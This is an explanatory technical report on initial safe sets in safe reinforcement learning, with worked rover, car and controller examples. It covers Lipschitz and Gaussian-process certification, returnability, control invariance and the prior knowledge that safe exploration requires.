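# Initial Safe Sets for Reinforcement Learning Under Unknown Dynamics: Requirements, Sources and Certification

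## What is an initial safe set?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts, receives a numerical reward for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The method works well where errors do no harm, as in a video game, but a drone that flies into a wall or a rover that overturns on Mars cannot try again. Safe exploration is the branch of the field that studies how such machines can learn without failing.

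An initial safe set is the set of situations that the designers know to be safe before the agent takes its first action. Some papers call it the safe seed. The agent starts in this set and uses the data it gathers there to work out which neighbouring situations are also safe. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) calls safe exploration "hopeless" for an agent that does not start somewhere safe.

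### A rover on unfamiliar ground

In their test case, a simulated rover explores a 120 by 70 metre patch of Mars whose heights come from orbital measurements. The rover's *state* is the one-metre square on which it stands. In each state it has four *actions*: up, down, left and right. The *transition dynamics* are the rule that gives, for each state and action, either the next state or the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of each possible next state $s'$. A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, for choosing actions. States, actions, dynamics and rewards together make up a *Markov decision process*, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the rover got there.

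Safety is expressed as a constraint. The rover can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees; on anything steeper it fails and may be damaged. Turchetta and colleagues set the limit at 25 degrees for caution. The *constraint set* contains all states that currently satisfy the constraint. The *safe set* is usually smaller, because it contains only states from which the agent can keep satisfying the constraint for as long as required. For example, a rover sliding on loose sand towards a cliff is in the constraint set while it is still within the slope limit, but it is outside the safe set if no action can stop the slide. The initial safe set is the part of the safe set that the designers can vouch for in advance, such as a flat area around the landing site.

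### What may be unknown

The rover's designers may not know where its actions lead (the dynamics), which states break the limit (the constraint), or both. SafeMDP, the algorithm of Turchetta and colleagues, assumes known, deterministic dynamics. It must learn a safety function $r(s)$ from the rover's noisy measurements, and $r(s)$ must stay above a threshold $h$. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) studies the opposite case, in which a drone with an inexact model of its response to the controls flies among obstacles at known positions. The proofs in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) also treat only the dynamics as unknown, though the implementation learns the cost function too.

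Whether to put an unknown in the dynamics or the constraint is partly a modelling choice. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) simulated a rover at the same Martian coordinates that Turchetta and colleagues later used. Moldovan and Abbeel put the unknown heights in the dynamics, so it was uncertain whether a given move would succeed. In SafeMDP, Turchetta and colleagues put the unknown heights in the constraint instead. Their dynamics treat Mars as flat and every move succeeds, so they could assume known dynamics without knowing the terrain.

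### Safety at every step and safety on average

Papers also promise different things under the word "safe". Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect seven ways of writing a safety constraint. One of the most popular limits the expected cost of an episode, meaning one run from start to reset:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H} \gamma^h c(s_h, a_h)\right] \le \xi$$

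Here $c$ is the cost of a step, $H$ the length of the episode, $\gamma$ a discount factor that gives later steps less weight, and $\xi$ the budget. This formulation is usually called a *constrained Markov decision process*, although Wachi and colleagues use that name for all seven versions. A much stricter formulation requires $\mathbb{P}_\pi[c(s_h, a_h) \le \xi] = 1$ at every step $h$.

Suppose each step the rover takes on ground that is too steep has a cost of 1, with no discounting and a budget of 0.1. A policy that takes one such step in every tenth run and none in the others meets the average limit exactly. But it violates the every-step constraint, and the rover may not survive that step.

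The two kinds of promise are connected. The probability of visiting any unsafe state is never larger than the expected number of unsafe visits, so a tight enough limit on the average also limits the probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this fact to set a cost limit. Over $T+1$ steps, it assigns a cost of $1 - \frac{\delta}{T+1}$ to each unsafe state and $-\frac{\delta}{T+1}$ to each safe one, and requires the expected total to be at most zero. Without discounting, this allows at most $\delta$ unsafe visits on average, so the probability that any occurs is also at most $\delta$. The converse does not hold. Suppose a policy enters unsafe states in only one run out of a hundred, but spends fifty steps in them when it does. It meets a 1 per cent limit on the probability, but it averages half an unsafe visit per run, far more than the 0.01 that the corresponding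 cost limit allows.

The period a safety guarantee covers also matters. Prajapat and colleagues observe that methods built on the constrained process typically guarantee safety for the final policy but not during learning. Wendl and colleagues' cost limit holds in every episode, including during learning, but it applies to an average; they leave constraints on particular states, holding with high probability, to future work. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats constraints that must hold with probability one, even during training. Most every-step guarantees are slightly weaker. For example, SafeMDP's theorem guarantees that the whole trajectory stays above the threshold with probability at least $1 - \delta$, provided the assumptions are true.

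### Getting home again

A rover can obey a slope limit and still roll gently into a crater it cannot climb out of, which ends its exploration. Moldovan and Abbeel built their definition of safety around this problem. A Markov decision process is *ergodic* if some policy leads from any state to any other, so the agent can eventually undo every mistake. Standard exploration algorithms assumed ergodicity, but most physical systems lack it because some mistakes, such as crashing a helicopter, are irreversible.

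Their remedy was to allow only policies that preserve a way home. Let $s_0$ be the home state, $\pi_o$ the outbound policy, and $T$ a random moment at which the operators recall the rover. The policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{P \sim \beta}\left[\, p_{\text{home}}(\pi_o, \pi_r, P) \,\right] \ge \delta$$

where $p_{\text{home}}$ is the probability, under dynamics $P$, that a rover which leaves $s_0$, follows $\pi_o$ until time $T$ and then switches to $\pi_r$ gets back to $s_0$, and $\beta$ is a belief, a probability distribution over the possible dynamics. In words, the chance of a successful return, averaged over everything the dynamics might be, is at least $\delta$. (Here $\delta$ is the probability of success. In most of the later papers it is the probability of failure.) A single return policy has to serve for the whole belief. If the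 way back is on the left in one possible world and straight up in another, a route home certainly exists, but a rover that cannot tell the two worlds apart has no reliable way of taking it.

The home state in Moldovan and Abbeel's work is, in effect, an initial safe set with one member. Deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so they optimised under a stricter constraint that is tractable. They tested the method for 15,000 steps on a simulated area of 2 by 1 kilometres and scored the rover by how much its uncertainty about the terrain fell. With no safety constraint, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and scored 3,214. At a safety level of 0.98 it scored 7,680, more than twice as much. Lowering the level to 0.70 raised the score to 35,975 but permitted a much larger chance that the rover would never return.

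### Three tools for judging places not yet visited

To leave the initial set, the agent needs a reason to think that a new state is safe before going there. The simplest reason is smoothness. A function $r$ has *Lipschitz constant* $L$ if

$$|r(s) - r(s')| \le L\, d(s, s')$$

for any two states at distance $d$, so that its value cannot change by more than $L$ per unit of distance. If the rover knows that safety at its present position is at least 0.6 above the threshold, and $L$ is 0.2 per metre, then every point within three metres satisfies the constraint. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, call this test the safe set operator. A larger $L$ shrinks the circle, and an $L$ set too low makes the conclusion unsound.

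Measurements are noisy, so the value at the present position is itself uncertain. A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that gives, for each input, a prediction $\mu$ and a measure of uncertainty $\sigma$, which is small near existing data and grows away from it. SafeMDP uses the interval

$$Q_t(s) = \left[\mu_{t-1}(s) \pm \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(s)\right]$$

and counts a state as safe on the strength of the lower end. (This $\beta_t$ is a number, unrelated to the belief $\beta$ above.) The factor $\beta_t$ sets the width, and theory says how large it must be for the true function to lie inside the intervals at all states and all times with probability $1 - \delta$. The calculation needs a bound on how complicated the true function is, and the user has to supply that bound.

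The same idea applies to unknown dynamics. The *plausible models* after $n$ rounds of data are all the dynamics that stay within the error bars:

$$\mathcal{F}_n = \{f : |f(s,a) - \mu_n(s,a)| \le \beta_n \sigma_n(s,a) \text{ for all } s, a\}$$

Wendl and colleagues also keep the restrictions from earlier rounds, so a model that earlier data ruled out remains excluded. A plan that is safe under every plausible model is safe on the real system, as long as the plausible models include the real dynamics.

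### The expansion loop

Most of the algorithms in this report combine these tools in a loop. The agent starts in the known set and collects data at states that are certified safe but still uncertain. The data narrow the intervals, which lets the algorithm certify more states. The loop repeats until there are no informative states left that the agent can safely reach.

In SafeMDP, the rover picks the state with the widest confidence interval among the safe states whose measurement might certify something new. It drives there by the shortest safe path, takes a measurement, and updates the Gaussian process. In 525 rounds it explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area. A version that did not require a way back soon got stuck, and one that ignored the slope limit crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe action. The experiment used a fixed $\beta_t = 2$, which is less cautious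 than the theorem requires, so it shows that the loop can work in practice but does not test the guarantee.

When the dynamics are unknown, the agent may also fail to reach the state it wants to measure. Prajapat and colleagues address this by choosing a policy that returns to the safe set under *every* plausible model and passes through an informative state under *at least one*. If the real system follows that one model closely, the agent gets its measurement; otherwise, it learns that the model was wrong somewhere along the route.

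### A set, a policy or a model

Starting knowledge can be a list of safe states, a policy that the designers trust, or a model of the dynamics with a bound on its error. Designers can often derive one of these from another.

In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) write the true dynamics as $f = h + g$, where $h$ is a known model from first principles and $g$ is an unknown error. First-principles models tend to be accurate near the system's normal operating point, so an engineer can use $h$ to design a policy that keeps the system stable close to that point. The states where the policy succeeds form the initial safe set. They state that the same policy is not safe elsewhere.

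Wendl and colleagues begin with a simulator $\mu_0$ and a bound $u$ on the gap between simulation and reality. Together these define the first set of plausible dynamics, $\mathcal{F}_0 = \{f : |f - \mu_0| \le u\}$. A *safe policy prior* is a policy that stays within the cost budget for every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}_0$. Their method then enlarges an implicit set of safe *policies* rather than an explicit region of states. One can also fit the first model to recorded data instead of using a simulator.

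Deriving a policy from a set is harder. When the dynamics are known, as in SafeMDP, the agent can look up which action keeps it in the set, but when they are unknown, it cannot determine from the set alone how to stay there. Prajapat and colleagues therefore assume both a set and a policy that keeps the system in it under all plausible models.

Moldovan and Abbeel argued that safety is a property of policies, not states. In their counterexample, a safe policy and an unsafe one take the same action in the same state but differ in how often they take it. A ledge that gives way once in a thousand crossings is acceptable for a rover that crosses once but likely to destroy one that goes back and forth all year. The objection is right for any system with a small risk at each step, but a definition of a safe set can account for it by fixing a time span. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) do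 this in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, where each state in the set has a policy that keeps the system inside for $N$ steps with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$.

### From 2012 to 2026

Moldovan and Abbeel's 2012 paper introduced the idea of guaranteeing that an agent can return to where it started. In 2015 Sui and colleagues, working on the optimisation of unknown functions, showed how to grow a region of safe inputs from a seed, but in their setting one could move directly from any input to any other. SafeMDP combined the two ideas in 2016 for finite state spaces with known dynamics. A year later Berkenkamp and colleagues extended the approach to continuous systems with partly unknown dynamics, but Wendl and colleagues note that this required resetting the system by hand at every time step. Prajapat and colleagues removed the need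 for resets in 2025. In January 2026 Wendl and colleagues replaced the explicit set with a cautious policy and trained a real remote-controlled race car, which reached roughly twice the reward of its starting policy while staying within its cost limit. In April 2026 Hashimoto and colleagues estimated a safe set directly from recorded transitions under unknown dynamics. Their comparison of what each family of methods needs before learning starts still lists an initial seed set for their own method.

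## Can an agent learn safely with no prior knowledge?

An agent that has no prior knowledge of its environment cannot guarantee that even its first move is safe. Suppose a rover starts on a narrow ridge in thick fog and can drive left or right. In world A, the ground drops away on the left and is level on the right. In world B, it is the other way round. The rover's sensors give the same readings in both worlds until it moves, so any rule for choosing the first move gives the same choice, or the same odds, in both.

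If the rover goes left with probability $p$, it survives with probability $1-p$ in world A and $p$ in world B. The smaller of these is at most one half, and only a coin flip achieves one half. A cleverer algorithm does not help, because the rover gets the data needed to distinguish the two worlds only after it moves. With more directions, the worst-case chance of survival can be lower. If only one of $m$ directions is safe, there are $m$ possible worlds. The rover's chances of survival in these worlds add up to one, so in at least one of them its chance is $1/m$ or less.

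The problem is the same whether the dynamics or the constraint is unknown. A rover still faces it if it knows exactly which square each move leads to but not which of the two squares is too steep.

The argument fails under any assumption that leaves at least one action safe in every world still possible. Ruling out world B does this, and so does adding a helper who can see through the fog. A third action, such as staying put, also works if the designers know it is safe in both worlds. But a rover that only stays put learns nothing. To learn which world it is in, it needs an action that is safe in both worlds and whose visible results differ between them, such as prodding the ground on one side with an arm.

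The other option is to accept a failure. If the operators can replace a lost rover, they learn from the first fall which world they are in, and no later rover needs to fall.

### From possible systems to a safe place to start

*Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2023) turns this reasoning into a method for calculating an initial safe set. The constraint set $S$ is known, and the state follows $x_{t+1} = f_\star(x_t)$, where $f_\star$ is unknown. Any controller is fixed in advance and counts as part of $f_\star$, so the learner chooses only where to start the system. It then runs the system for $T$ steps, records the states, and picks the next starting point.

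Their key assumption is an *initial uncertainty set* $U_0$, a set of candidate dynamics that contains the true one. After $k$ runs, the plausible models $U_k$ are the candidates that still fit the data. The safe starting points are those from which every remaining candidate keeps the system inside $S$:

$$S_k^T = \bigcap_{f \in U_k} \{x : x, f(x), \ldots, f^{(T)}(x) \in S\}$$

Here $f^{(T)}$ means $f$ applied $T$ times, and $S_0^T$ is the initial safe set, which is fully determined by $S$ and $U_0$. Each run can only remove candidates, so the safe set never shrinks. If $U_0$ contains the true dynamics, the guarantee holds with certainty at all $T$ steps. If $U_0$ is too broad, the intersection may be empty, as it is for the rover on the ridge.

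Their most complete result is for linear systems and one-step runs. The dynamics are $x_{t+1} = A_\star x_t$, where $A_\star$ is an unknown $n \times n$ matrix, and both $S$ and $U_0$ are polyhedra (sets defined by linear inequalities). To check a starting point $x$, the algorithm takes each inequality $h_i^\top y \le b_i$ that defines $S$ and tests whether the maximum of $h_i^\top A x$ over all matrices $A$ in $U_k$ is at most $b_i$. For a fixed $x$, finding this maximum is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. But the algorithm also has to choose $x$, so Ahmadi and colleagues replace each maximisation with its dual, a minimisation problem with the same optimal value. The minimum is at most $b_i$ if any feasible dual solution has a value of at most $b_i$, so one larger linear program can choose $x$ and the dual variables together. The values of $x$ that it allows are exactly the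 one-step safe starting points.

The learning algorithm then works as follows:

1. Find the cheapest safe starting point, given a cost for starting at each state.
2. If this point is a linear combination of earlier starting points, its result would add nothing new. In that case, look for a safe point in a new direction and shift the start slightly towards it.
3. If there is no safe point in a new direction, and more than one matrix is still possible, report that safe learning is impossible.
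4. Otherwise run the system for one step, discard the matrices that disagree with the result, and repeat.

Runs from $n$ linearly independent points fully determine the matrix, so the algorithm either recovers the system from at most $n$ one-step runs or proves that no safe method could. If it stops before recovering the matrix, every safe starting point is a linear combination of points already tried, so the results from all of them are already predictable. Any other safe sequence of experiments would use only combinations of the same points, so it could not rule out any of the remaining matrices. This impossibility proof also covers longer runs, since a starting point that is safe for $T$ steps is safe for one.

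If $A_\star$ lies in the interior of $U_0$, every method, safe or not, needs at least $n$ one-step measurements. Safety therefore doesn't increase the number of measurements needed in this setting, but it does restrict where they can start.

### A safe set with one point

In a two-dimensional example from the same paper, the agent has only one safe starting point. Both coordinates must stay between 1 and 3. The diagonal entries of the matrix lie between 1 and 2, and the off-diagonal entries between 0 and 1. In the worst case the next state is $(2x_1 + x_2,\; x_1 + 2x_2)$, so only $(1,1)$ keeps both coordinates at 3 or below.

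Let the true matrix have rows $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. A run from $(1,1)$ leads to $(1,2)$, so the first row must add up to 1, and within the allowed ranges only $(1,0)$ does. The second row adds up to 2, which leaves many possibilities, but the safe set has already grown from a point to a region that includes $(2,1)$. A run from $(2,1)$ leads to $(2,3)$, which determines the second row. A method that fixed all its starting points in advance could have used only $(1,1)$ and could never have identified the matrix.

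The same prior knowledge leads to a different outcome if the true matrix has rows $(2,1)$ and $(0.5, 1.5)$. The first run leads to $(3,2)$ and reveals that the first row is $(2,1)$. With that row, starting from any other point would push the system out of bounds, so the safe set stays at one point, the second row stays unknown, and the algorithm reports that safe learning is impossible. The designers in this example could not have known before the first run whether safe learning would succeed.

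A small initial safe set can be enough to learn the dynamics. In a four-state test, Ahmadi and colleagues required each coordinate to stay between −1 and 1 and assumed only that each of the sixteen entries of the dynamics matrix lay between −4 and 4. A start is then safe if the absolute values of its coordinates add up to at most one quarter. That region has about one six-thousandth of the volume of the constraint set. The algorithm recovered the true matrix in four runs, and did the same for 100 more random matrices. Using each result to choose the next start lowered the average total cost to −1.22, compared with −0.77 for starting points fixed in advance.

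### Longer runs and systems that are not linear

One-step safety guarantees only that the state after one step is inside $S$. The next step may take it outside, so someone has to stop or reset the system after every measurement. *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems from Short Trajectories* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2020) covered runs of one and two steps, and the 2023 paper added runs that never end.

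When each run lasts two steps, the uncertainty set is an ellipsoid instead of a polyhedron. The position after two steps is $A^2x$, which is quadratic in the unknown matrix, but a semidefinite program (which generalizes the linear program and is harder to solve) still describes the safe starting points exactly. Each run gives two measurements, so $\lceil n/2 \rceil$ runs are enough to learn almost every matrix if the initial safe set has nonzero volume. The identity matrix is an exception, because the system never moves and the second measurement repeats the first. According to the paper, an exact and tractable description is unlikely for three steps or more.

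Safety over an infinite run requires much stronger prior knowledge. If $S$ is bounded and the initial safe set has volume, no candidate in $U_0$ may have an eigenvalue larger than one in absolute value, since the state would then grow without limit from almost any start. The method assumes slightly more, that every candidate is stable, so the state shrinks towards zero over time. Even with a single known matrix, deciding whether one starting point is safe forever is NP-hard, so the method computes a smaller set instead. For every candidate matrix, it finds an ellipsoid inside $S$ that the matrix maps into itself, then keeps only the points that lie in all of these ellipsoids. For almost every true matrix, one run of $n$ steps from a random point in this set is enough to identify the system.

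In 100 random two-state systems, the average total starting cost was 3.53 with one-step safety, 1.95 with two-step safety and 2.02 with infinite safety. One-step learning had the highest average because it had to start the system twice instead of once.

Real systems are rarely linear, so the paper also covers $f_\star(x) = A_\star x + g_\star(x)$, with a limit on the size of the nonlinear part $g_\star$. In a four-state example, each coordinate must stay between −1 and 1, and $g_\star$ can shift each one by at most $\gamma$. This possible shift leaves less room, so the width of the initial safe set is proportional to $1 - \gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.8$, it is a fifth of its width in the linear case. Above $\gamma = 1$, no start can be guaranteed safe, because the designers do not know enough to rule out harmful dynamics, even if the true dynamics are harmless.

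### Knowing one safe controller

Once the agent chooses actions at every step, it needs a safe response to each position it might reach. Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study this in one of the simplest control problems. A position $x_t$ and a control $u_t$ give the next position

$$x_{t+1} = a^\star x_t + b^\star u_t + w_t$$

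where $w_t$ is random noise. The agent pays a cost that grows with the square of the position and the square of the control. The dynamics $a^\star$ and $b^\star$ are unknown and the permitted interval is known. The expected next position, $a^\star x_t + b^\star u_t$, must stay in that interval at every step of a run of $T$ steps. The guarantee has a probability of failure that shrinks faster than $1/T$.

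In Schiffer and Janson's system, an agent with no prior knowledge has a first action that is safe for all values of $a^\star$ and $b^\star$, but no second action that is. The paper states that no first action is safe either, but the system starts at zero, where doing nothing keeps the expected position at zero whatever the dynamics are. Doing nothing also reveals nothing about $a^\star$ or $b^\star$, and the noise then moves the system. From any other position, whatever control the agent picks is unsafe for some large enough value of $a^\star$.

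They make two assumptions to avoid this problem. The first is a known range for each of $a^\star$ and $b^\star$, which serves as $U_0$. The second is a known starting controller $C^{\text{init}}$ that keeps the expected position inside the interval with a small margin. The algorithm needs this margin because it learns by adding small random changes to the controller's output. The margin shrinks as $T$ grows. Apart from the margin, the second assumption is only that the designers can identify some safe controller.

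When the noise is bounded, narrow enough ranges supply the controller. Take any guess $(a,b)$ from the ranges and use $u = -\frac{a}{b}x$, which would bring the expected position to zero if the guess were right. The error is at most

$$\left(1 + \frac{\bar a}{\underline b}\right) |x| \cdot \text{size}$$

where $\bar a$ is the largest possible $a^\star$, $\underline b$ is the smallest possible $b^\star$, and size is the width of the wider range. For example, let $x$ be a room's distance from its target temperature. The expected temperature must stay within 1 degree of the target, and the noise adds up to half a degree, so $|x|$ is at most 1.5. If $a^\star$ is between 0.8 and 1 and $b^\star$ is between 1 and 1.2, the error is at most $2 \times 1.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$ degrees, and the controller is safe. If both ranges were twice as wide, with $\bar a$ and $\underline b$ unchanged, the limit would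 be 1.2 degrees and the calculation would no longer prove anything.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Schiffer and Janson knew of no work that had measured exactly how much prior information safe learning needs. Their requirement is close to the minimum. As $T$ grows, it approaches the condition that one controller is safe for every candidate in the ranges and the designers know which one. Their theorems cover only one-dimensional positions and controls, though they expect much of the work to extend beyond this case.

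### What it costs not to know a safe policy

Assuming that a safe policy exists is much weaker than assuming that the agent knows one. On the ridge, "go right" is safe in world A and "go left" is safe in world B, so a safe policy exists in both worlds, but knowing this doesn't help the rover choose a direction. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) quantifies the effect of this difference when safety is an average over an episode. The transition probabilities, rewards and costs are unknown. There are $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, and the expected total cost of an episode must not exceed a limit $\tau$.

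In the first case, the agent knows a policy $\pi^0$ whose expected cost $c^0$ is strictly below the limit $\tau$. The algorithm runs $\pi^0$ and uses the data to make deliberately high estimates of the cost of each action. Once the high estimate for $\pi^0$ falls below the midpoint between $c^0$ and $\tau$, the algorithm picks the policy with the best optimistic estimate of reward among those whose high cost estimate is within the limit. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every episode stays within the limit. Over $K$ episodes, the total reward lost compared with the best safe policy grows only as $\sqrt{K}$, so the loss per episode tends to zero.

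Liu and colleagues combine $\pi^0$ with a small share of the best policy to show that the cautious constraint still leaves room to improve on $\pi^0$. However, the limit applies to an average, so "zero violation" still allows failures in individual episodes.

In the second case, the agent does not know any safe policy, but it must still know that one exists with expected cost $c^0$. The algorithm now uses low estimates of cost, and in episode $k$ it tightens the limit by an amount $\epsilon_k$ that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{k}$. A penalty on cost rises whenever the estimated cost exceeds the tightened limit. Early episodes may break the true limit, but the total violation stays below a constant however many episodes follow. With earlier algorithms for this case, the total violation could grow as $\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ episodes.

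The total is a net figure, though:

$$\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(V^{\pi_k}_c - \tau\right)\right)_+$$

where $V^{\pi_k}_c$ is the expected cost of the policy in episode $k$ and the plus sign replaces a negative total with zero. Episodes below the limit cancel episodes above it. Suppose a fall costs 1 and the limit is 0.1. A rover that drives off the ridge in the first episode then adds 0.9 to the sum. If its replacements stay safe at no cost, each subtracts 0.1, and after nine of them the recorded violation is zero. This measure suits a budget for fuel or money, where later savings really do make up for earlier overspending. It is a poor measure of crashes.

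The constants are also very large. In a toy problem with ten states, four actions, ten steps per episode, a gap of 1 between $c^0$ and $\tau$, and $\delta = 0.05$, the first algorithm's formula would have it use $\pi^0$ for more than a hundred million episodes, even if its estimates of the costs and transitions were already exact. In the second algorithm, $\epsilon_k$ takes about 170 billion episodes to fall to half the gap, the point from which the proof treats the tightened problem as reliably solvable. A practical system could use much smaller constants, but the proofs would no longer apply to it.

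Both results also depend on the number of states, which rules them out for large problems. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) removes this dependence when the value functions are linear in $d$ known features. Its algorithm keeps the expected total within the limit in every episode, with high probability, and the lost reward again grows as $\sqrt{K}$. The algorithm's computing time does not depend on the number of states. The best earlier algorithm for the linear case allowed violations that grew as $\sqrt{K}$, and its computing time grew as $K^H$.

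The algorithm still needs a known safe policy, but it has to fall back on it less often. Kitamura and colleagues show this in a one-step version of the problem, which has no dynamics and where the reward and safety functions are both unknown. The algorithm uses the safe policy only while it is too uncertain about how safe that policy is. The number of such rounds grows only logarithmically with $K$, the total number of rounds.

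The number also grows as $1/\xi^2$, where $\xi$ is the margin by which the safe policy meets the limit. Some of this growth is unavoidable. For the one-step problem, Kitamura and colleagues cite a lower bound on lost reward that also contains a $1/\xi^2$ term. If the known policy is only just safe, any algorithm that respects the limit may therefore have to give up a lot of reward before it finds a better policy.

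## What conditions must an initial safe set meet?

Besides keeping the agent safe, an initial safe set must let it move about and gather data, or the agent will learn nothing.

### A car in front of a wall

Suppose a car is 10 metres from a wall and its brakes take 5 m/s off its speed every second. Its state is its distance $d$ from the wall and its speed $v$ towards it, and the constraint is that it must not hit the wall. With a braking rate of $b$, the car needs a distance of

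$$\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

to stop. At 8 m/s it needs 6.4 metres, so it can stop in time. At 12 m/s it needs 14.4 metres. It has not hit anything yet, so it is still in the constraint set, but no action can prevent the crash. The safe set contains the states with $v^2 \le 10d$, which allows speeds of up to 10 m/s at this distance.

Now suppose the designers know only that $b$ is between 4 and 6 m/s². At 9.5 m/s the car would actually stop in 9.0 metres, but with the weakest possible brakes it would need 11.3 metres, so the designers cannot certify that speed as safe at 10 metres. The largest set they can certify is $v^2 \le 8d$, which lowers the speed limit at 10 metres to 8.9 m/s.

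Recent papers use different names for these sets. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, call the constraint set the "safe set". Their "feasible set" contains the states from which a given policy never violates the constraint. The car at 12 m/s is in their safe set but not in their feasible set. The feasible set depends on the policy, so the car at 8 m/s is in it only if the policy brakes in time. In their emergency-braking test, the boundary their method learned followed the reference boundary over most of the state space. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, count a set as safe only if the agent can stay in it forever, so no safe set in their sense contains the car at 12 m/s.

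### The starting point and the constraint

Proofs of safe exploration usually work by induction. They show that if the current set meets certain conditions, the next, larger set meets them too. The initial safe set is the base case, and the designers themselves have to ensure that it meets the conditions.

The set must contain the state in which the agent actually starts, $s_{\text{init}} \in S_0$. A safety proof for a car at 8 m/s does not apply if the car starts at 12 m/s. A faulty speedometer can cause the same failure if it shows 8.5 m/s, which is inside the certified set, when the true speed is 9.2 m/s, which is outside it. A standard Markov decision process assumes that the agent knows its state exactly, so proofs that use this model do not cover sensor error.

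Every state in the set must also satisfy the constraint. In SafeMDP, where the dynamics are known and the safety function is not, this means $r(s) \ge h$ for all $s \in S_0$. The algorithm assumes this without checking it. Turchetta and colleagues give every state in $S_0$ an initial confidence interval of $[h, \infty)$, and later measurements can only narrow an interval. In the version of the algorithm that the theorem covers, the lower end can therefore never fall below $h$ for these states, so the algorithm cannot remove an unsafe state that the designers included by mistake.

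### Staying inside the set

A set $S$ is *control invariant* if every state in it has an action that keeps the system inside:

$$\text{for every } s \in S \text{ there is an action } a \text{ with } f(s,a) \in S$$

The car's safe set, $v^2 \le 10d$, has this property. Each metre of full braking lowers both $v^2$ and $10d$ by 10, so the inequality still holds. The constraint set lacks this property because it includes the car at 12 m/s.

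When the dynamics are random, an action can have several outcomes, and a safe set must account for all of them. Roderick and colleagues study this case with an algorithm called Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE). They assume that the dynamics are unknown but the rewards are known, and that a negative reward marks a dangerous action. Their initial safe set $Z_0$ contains state-action pairs instead of states, so it specifies which actions are permitted in each state. They call such a set $Z$ *closed* if, for every pair $(s,a)$ in $Z$ and every next state $s'$ with transition probability $T(s,a,s') > 0$, there is an action $a'$ with $(s',a')$ in $Z$. An agent that takes only permitted actions therefore always reaches a state with another permitted action. A closed set is safe if none of its pairs has a negative reward.

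This definition rules out even very unlikely exits. Roderick and colleagues point out that an agent facing a fixed chance of danger at every step will certainly encounter it if it runs for long enough.

No finite amount of data can show that an outcome is impossible rather than very rare. Roderick and colleagues therefore assume a known number $\tau$ such that every possible outcome has a probability of at least $\tau$. If $\tau$ is 0.05, a possible outcome has about a one in five million chance of not appearing in 300 tries, so the agent can confidently exclude an outcome it hasn't seen by then.

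The agent cannot check $Z_0$ in this way before it starts, because the tries might end in the slip. ASE instead discards every model in which $Z_0$ is not closed. If the designers are wrong and $Z_0$ is not closed, ASE also discards the true dynamics, and its guarantee no longer applies.

Roderick and colleagues tested ASE in a simulated grid world with islands of safe ground among dangerous cells. Three algorithms that were free to leave the certified set reached 85, 915 and 5,016 dangerous states on average. ASE and the other algorithms that chose only from the certified set reached none, either there or in a simulated platform game.

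### Moving around and getting back

An agent can stay in a control invariant set forever and still get stuck. Suppose the car has no reverse gear and tests its brakes by driving forward a little and stopping. Each test is safe but uses up some of the distance to the wall. Eventually the car is parked against the wall and cannot run another test. Most algorithms therefore also require *returnability*, the ability to get back to the known safe set by a safe path.

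Turchetta and colleagues define this with an operator that adds the states one move away from a target set $\overline{S}$:

$$R^{\text{ret}}(S, \overline{S}) = \overline{S} \cup \{s \in S : f(s,a) \in \overline{S} \text{ for some action } a\}$$

Applying it again adds the states two moves away. Repeating this until there is nothing left to add gives $\overline{R}^{\text{ret}}(S, \overline{S})$, the set of all states that can reach $\overline{S}$ by a path through $S$. The initial safe set must satisfy $s' \in \overline{R}^{\text{ret}}(S_0, \{s\})$ for any two of its states $s$ and $s'$, so the rover can get from any state in the set to any other without leaving it. If the initial set has this property, the rover can also move safely between any two states in each later set.

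The equivalent property in ASE is that $Z_0$ is *communicating*. It must be closed, and for each state in it, some policy that uses only permitted moves must reach that state with probability one from anywhere in the set.

An agent that is certain to reach a state eventually may still take too long to get there. A rover on loose sand that slides back a metre twice as often as it gains one will eventually climb 20 metres, but on average it needs millions of attempts. Roderick and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that, in any communicating set, the agent can reach any state with probability at least one half within a number of steps polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. They give a walk with equal chances of moving forwards and backwards as a violation of this assumption, but such a walk takes roughly $n^2$ steps to cover $n$ positions, which is polynomial. The time becomes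 exponential only when the agent is more likely to move backwards than forwards, as the rover is on the sand.

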